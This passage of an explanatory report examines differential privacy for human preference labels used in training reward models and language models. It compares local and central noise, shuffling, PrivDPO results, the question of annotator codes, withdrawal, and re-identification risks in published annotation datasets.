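A prepared prompt in Community Alignment has about eleven annotators. If their votes were evenly divided, adding noise at ε₀ = 1 would make them about as informative as the raw votes of two or three people.

A shuffler can reduce the number of extra labels that noise requires. Suppose 3,603 people answer one question and the organisers want an ε of 0.15 against readers of the results. Without a shuffler, each device must provide that ε itself, which takes about 180 times as many labels as a raw vote. By the direct calculation used earlier, adding a shuffler means that ε₀ = 2 on each device is enough, which takes only 1.7 times as many labels as a raw vote. If the shuffler fails, however, the annotators have only the weaker protection of ε₀ = 2.

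### Training a reward model on noisy labels

A reward model can combine evidence from many items, so it does not need an accurate vote on each one. Chowdhury and colleagues worked out how much noise still costs. They assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of d known features, and that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. When the number of labels n is large, no method that sees only locally private labels can guarantee an average squared error in the weights below a constant times

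d/n + d / ((e^ε₀ − 1)² · n).

The measure gives more weight to errors that affect comparisons like those in the data. The d/n term would be there even without any privacy. The noise adds the other term, which is about a third of d/n at ε₀ = 1 and 90 times d/n at ε₀ = 0.1.

To get close to this limit, the developer has to correct for the noise. If 99% of people prefer B, randomised response lowers the share of "B" messages to 73%. A developer who treated these messages as true labels would estimate B's lead at about 1 point instead of 4.6. Chowdhury and colleagues change the training objective so that the reversed labels cancel out on average. Their error bound for this method contains the same factor as the vote, 2.16 at ε₀ = 1. The bound matches the lower limit except for a factor that grows quickly with the range of the scores.

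Central privacy adds much less error than local privacy, because the trusted party adds noise only once, to the function that training minimises. If we ignore constants and the number of features, 10,000 labels give an error of about 0.01 without privacy. At ε = 0.5, local privacy adds about 0.015 to this error and central privacy adds about 0.0002. With a hundred times as many labels, the added error falls by a factor of ten under local privacy and a hundred under central privacy. The methods ranked in the same order in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 artificial labels.

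### When privacy is nearly free

Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, go further and say that central privacy comes "for free" when the dataset is large enough. In their setting, a developer has a fixed set of labels and must pick the best of several answers to each prompt. The expected loss from wrong picks shrinks exponentially with the number of labels, but more slowly when the best two answers have similar scores. In the private version, a trusted party adds Gaussian noise to the share of comparisons that each answer won. The loss still shrinks exponentially, with an exponent of the same order.

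The noise matters less as the number of comparisons grows because it shrinks faster than ordinary chance error. For two answers that people have compared m times, the noise has a standard deviation of 10.6/m at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, while the chance error is at most 0.5/√m. The two are equal at about 450 comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the noise is 0.011 and the chance error is at most 0.016. With eleven, they are 0.96 and 0.15, and since a share must be between 0 and 1, the noise is too large for the result to be useful.

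Chen and Tan's result therefore depends on how a dataset grows. They keep the list of prompts and answers fixed, so adding labels means comparing the same pairs more often. Preference datasets often grow by adding new prompts, and in PRISM each prompt has only one annotator. The proof also assumes that scores are a weighted sum of known features, that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that every prompt has a single best answer. Their method protects one label at a time, and the trusted party sees all the labels.

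### Experiments on human preferences

Jiang and colleagues trained language models on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons with and without privacy protection. They measured how often training had shifted the models towards the answer that people chose in new comparisons, where random guessing would score 50%. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model.

| Method | ε | Correct on new comparisons | What it protects | Who still sees the true labels |
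|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 64.8% | nothing | the developer |
| Their method, PrivDPO | 1 | 63.6% | one label | the developer |
| Randomised response without correction | 1 | 60.3% | one label | nobody, if annotators' devices add the noise |
| Noisy training of all parameters (DP-SGD) | 16 | 55% | one whole record, including the prompt and answers | the developer |

Two other small models lost 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points with PrivDPO at ε = 1. Most results come from a single training run, and repeated runs varied by about one point, so the smallest losses may be due to chance. The losses were clearer at ε = 0.5. Qwen2.5-3B scored 59.4%. When GPT-4.1 compared responses from the privately and ordinarily trained versions of all three models, it chose the private version's response 40% to 49% of the time.

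PrivDPO does better than uncorrected randomised response because its noise averages out. Suppose ψ measures how strongly the model still favours the rejected answer. At ε = 1, PrivDPO uses ψ + 0.58 with probability 0.73 and ψ − 1.58 otherwise, which averages to ψ.

The developer should be able to get the same accuracy without seeing the true labels. If annotators' devices reverse labels at random and the developer applies Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, the updates are the same as PrivDPO's apart from a constant factor. The small loss at ε = 1 is therefore also evidence about noise added on devices. The devices could also send their messages through a shuffler. The large size of Anthropic's dataset probably helped, since dividing its roughly 161,000 training comparisons by 4.7 still leaves the equivalent of about 34,000.

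Jiang and colleagues also tried to recover labels from the trained models. They measured how much training improved an attacker's guesses about labels in the training data, beyond any improvement on new data. The difference was 9.8 percentage points after ordinary training and close to zero after PrivDPO at ε = 0.5. A developer also has to protect the earlier stages of training. Developers usually train a model on the preferred answers first, which would reveal the preferences, so Jiang and colleagues trained theirs equally on both answers.

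DP-SGD protects more of the record. It limits how far any one record can move the model at each step, then adds noise to every parameter. But training took six times as long as usual, and the model still learned little about people's preferences, even at ε = 16, a weak privacy setting.

Survey data also show why a score is hard to interpret without its ε. Qi and colleagues trained a model to predict combined answers to the World Values Survey. Randomised response did best at ε = 16, with an error of 0.089, compared with 0.092 without privacy. But at ε = 16 the chance that even one of the 1,500 training labels changes is less than one in a thousand, so the two runs used practically the same data. Their test on Global OpinionQA, a collection of survey answers from many countries, is more informative. Training without privacy raised the similarity between the model's answers and people's from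 0.686 to 0.843. Randomised response raised it to 0.836 at ε = 5 but only to 0.748 at ε = 1, about 40% of the gain without privacy.

### Protecting everything one person contributed

All of these guarantees cover a single label or record. Without a shuffler, protecting a person with 67 labels at a total ε of 1 would require their device to divide ε among the labels. It would then report each label truthfully only 50.4% of the time, and an evenly split vote would need about 18,000 times as many labels as it would with raw labels for the same accuracy. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* shows that, for a fixed number of people and a fixed total ε, this method becomes less accurate as each person contributes more labels.

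The paper's method instead trains the model centrally. At every step, the program calculates the average change each sampled annotator's labels would make to the model, and checks that most of these averages are close together. It drops the outliers and adds just enough noise to hide any one of the remaining people. Averages over many labels vary less, so less noise is enough. This protects all of a person's labels from people who see the trained model, though the developer still holds the labels. Dropping outliers also carries a risk for minorities, because an outlier may be someone with an unusual opinion rather than a careless worker.

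The researchers tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using 1,800 annotators with 50 labels each and GPT-4 as the judge. At ε = 3, no private method beat the model from before preference training more than half the time. Raising ε to 8 increased their method's win rate with the small model Gemma-2-2B from 39% to 63%. But an ε of 8 allows one person's labels to make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely, so the model became useful only under a weak privacy guarantee.

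Separate shuffles do much better in theory. In the earlier example of 67 shared questions, the central ε for all of a person's answers was about 0.58. The developer would need only 4.7 times as many labels for an evenly split vote, but would learn about only 67 items.

### What teams lose without codes

Noise makes labels less accurate, but a developer can partly make up for it by collecting more. Unlinking removes the connections between one person's records, and more labels do not restore them. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) argue in *CrowdWorkSheets* that annotators are not interchangeable, because their experience affects how they judge. They describe a project on Twitter images and violence among gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which annotators with ties to the community gave significantly different labels from graduate students in social work who had trained for the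 task. A team that discovers such a difference after collection can act on it only if it can tell which annotator gave each label.

Some reweighting is possible without codes. If people over 55 gave 10% of the labels but make up 30% of a chatbot's users, a developer can give each of their labels about 3.9 times the weight of anyone else's, provided each row includes an age group. Giving each person equal weight requires codes. The busiest annotator in Community Alignment completed 249 conversations and the median annotator 26, so in unlinked data the busiest has nearly ten times the median annotator's influence. The platform could avoid this by limiting how much each person submits, since it can count tasks without reading the labels.

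Careless and malicious annotators are a harder problem. Organisers can check people's work before removing the codes, but afterwards they cannot trace a cheat's other labels. Noise also gives cheats more influence. At ε₀ = 1, the correction counts each "B" message as 1.58 votes for B and each "A" message as −0.58. An honest annotator who prefers B therefore adds one vote on average, while someone with a modified app that always sends "B" adds 1.58 every time. A single such message looks the same as an honest one.

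### Withdrawal

Annotators may also want to withdraw their responses after submitting them. Díaz and colleagues describe a fictional project in which annotators rate the toxicity of 20,000 tweets. The organisers deliberately keep no link between people and their responses, so they cannot remove anyone's ratings later. They explain this before the work starts and let annotators stop at any time. The same limit would apply in a real unlinked project, and it is most serious for someone who realises only later that one of their comments identifies them.

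Annotators could withdraw their data with a receipt instead of a code. An annotator's device would attach a different random number to every row and keep a private list of these numbers as the receipt. Nobody else could connect the rows until the annotator sent in the list to withdraw. But an employer could demand to see the list, and an annotator who lost it could no longer withdraw. Comparing the old and new versions of the file would also reveal the removed rows, as with any withdrawal from a published file.

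### Survey answers instead of codes

Researchers who study disagreement may not need to track individuals if they know enough about each annotator. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predicted how people would rate the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 4. Each annotator had rated 20 comments and answered questions about their media use and whether they had seen or been targets of toxic content.

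| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| The comment alone | 0.88 |
| The comment and a code for the annotator | 0.92 |
| The comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| The comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| The comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Survey answers worked as well as demographics, so a project could avoid asking about religion or sexual orientation and still predict how people differ. The poor result for codes is weaker evidence, because the model received them as text and Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a language model makes little use of such labels. They studied toxicity ratings, and preferences between chatbot answers may be harder to predict.

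Survey answers can serve as an annotator code. The original dataset had no such codes, so Fleisig and colleagues created one for each distinct combination of survey and demographic answers. Fewer than 9% of the combinations belonged to more than one person. Publishing the full answers beside every rating would therefore let readers link the ratings of most annotators.

Fewer and broader questions would reduce this risk. Five yes/no questions would divide 3,603 annotators into at most 32 groups, averaging about 113 people or more. But some groups could still be very small, and the model would have less information to predict from.

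### Alternatives to shuffling

Organisers have other ways to protect annotators, and most of them work against different attackers.

| Measure | Attacker it works against | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on devices, then shuffling | the developer and readers of the data | the answer, and which row is whose | more labels; no codes |
| Central differential privacy in training | people who use or inspect the model | one label or all of a person's labels, depending on the method | some accuracy; the developer must be trusted |
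| Publishing totals instead of rows | readers of the data | individual answers, if groups are large and varied | no study of individuals |
| Separate tables for text and labels | readers who recognise someone's writing | what the writer chose | reasons no longer explain choices |
| Coarser demographics | readers who know a few facts about a colleague | the identity of people in small groups | less detail about minorities |
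| Controlled access | casual readers and strangers | the whole file | staff time; fewer researchers can use the data |
| Early deletion of identity files | later intruders and future staff | the names behind the codes | no follow-up studies or late corrections |

Totals are safe only if readers cannot subtract one from another. Suppose OpenAI published the vote on each CoVal prompt for all annotators and again for those outside Switzerland. Only eight of the 1,012 annotators were Swiss, and about 17 people answered each prompt, so the two groups would usually differ by at most one person. If they differed by one, subtracting the totals would reveal that person's answer. A trusted organiser can prevent this by adding noise to each total. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 votes however many people took part. Randomised response with ε₀ = 1 gives an error of about 7 votes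 for 50 people and 58 for 3,603. But each further total about the same people adds to the overall ε, so the organiser has to limit how many it publishes.

Separating text from labels works best when the text does not reveal the label. In the invented record at the start, the comment "A gets the schools wrong" reveals which answer the teacher chose, even in a separate table. Prompts that annotators wrote, as in most Community Alignment comparisons, are even harder to separate from labels, because a label is meaningless without its prompt.

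The fictional project in *CrowdWorkSheets* combines two of the other measures. Its organisers use broad demographic categories so that no annotator is unique. They also ask researchers requesting the data to give their affiliation, contact details and purpose, and look closely at any plan to use the demographics. These checks deter strangers and leave a record of who has the file, but they do not limit what an approved researcher can work out from it or what happens if that researcher's copy leaks.

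A labelling company must keep payroll records, but it could destroy the list that links those records to annotator codes once the time for pay disputes has passed. This could have limited the harm from a breach like Mercor's. A thief would still learn who had worked for the company, but would have to rely on the text and other clues to find out what each person had chosen. Researchers, however, would no longer be able to invite the same people back, which CoVal and PRISM did.

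### Whether to keep the codes

The best argument for contributor-level data is that it helps people with minority opinions. In shuffled records, someone who disagrees with the majority for a consistent reason looks the same as someone who makes mistakes. Contributor codes let a team see the consistent disagreement and check whether the model works well for people who share that view. They also let annotators inspect, correct and withdraw their records.

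Private training also needs annotator codes, because a developer can limit one person's influence on a model only by knowing which labels are theirs. If the developer deletes the codes first, training can guarantee protection only for single labels, and the combined ε for someone with 67 labels may be up to 67 times as high. Deleting the codes therefore makes it harder to protect annotators from people who study the model, even though it protects them from people who read the data.

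The case against codes is that annotators bear most of the risk, while developers and researchers get most of the benefit. Anyone who recognises one of an annotator's comments can use the code to find all the other opinions that person gave in the dataset. The benefit can also be small. In PRISM-X, participants only slightly preferred a model that had learned their individual tastes. Ordinary preference training does not use codes, so there is little reason to include them in the file that a developer receives or publishes for that purpose.

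These are reasons to keep codes for a limited time within the organisation that checks the work, and to leave them out of public files. Researchers who need them could apply for access. This would not help annotators who mainly worry about the organisation itself, as a tutor who disagrees with xAI's guidelines might.

For them, a platform could issue a new code after every eight labels or so. The platform could still discard a careless batch, but it would not build up a long record under one code. If everyone answered the same eight evenly split questions, each person's raw answers would match those of about 14 others among 3,603. The batches would have to contain the same items for everyone and no text written by the annotator.
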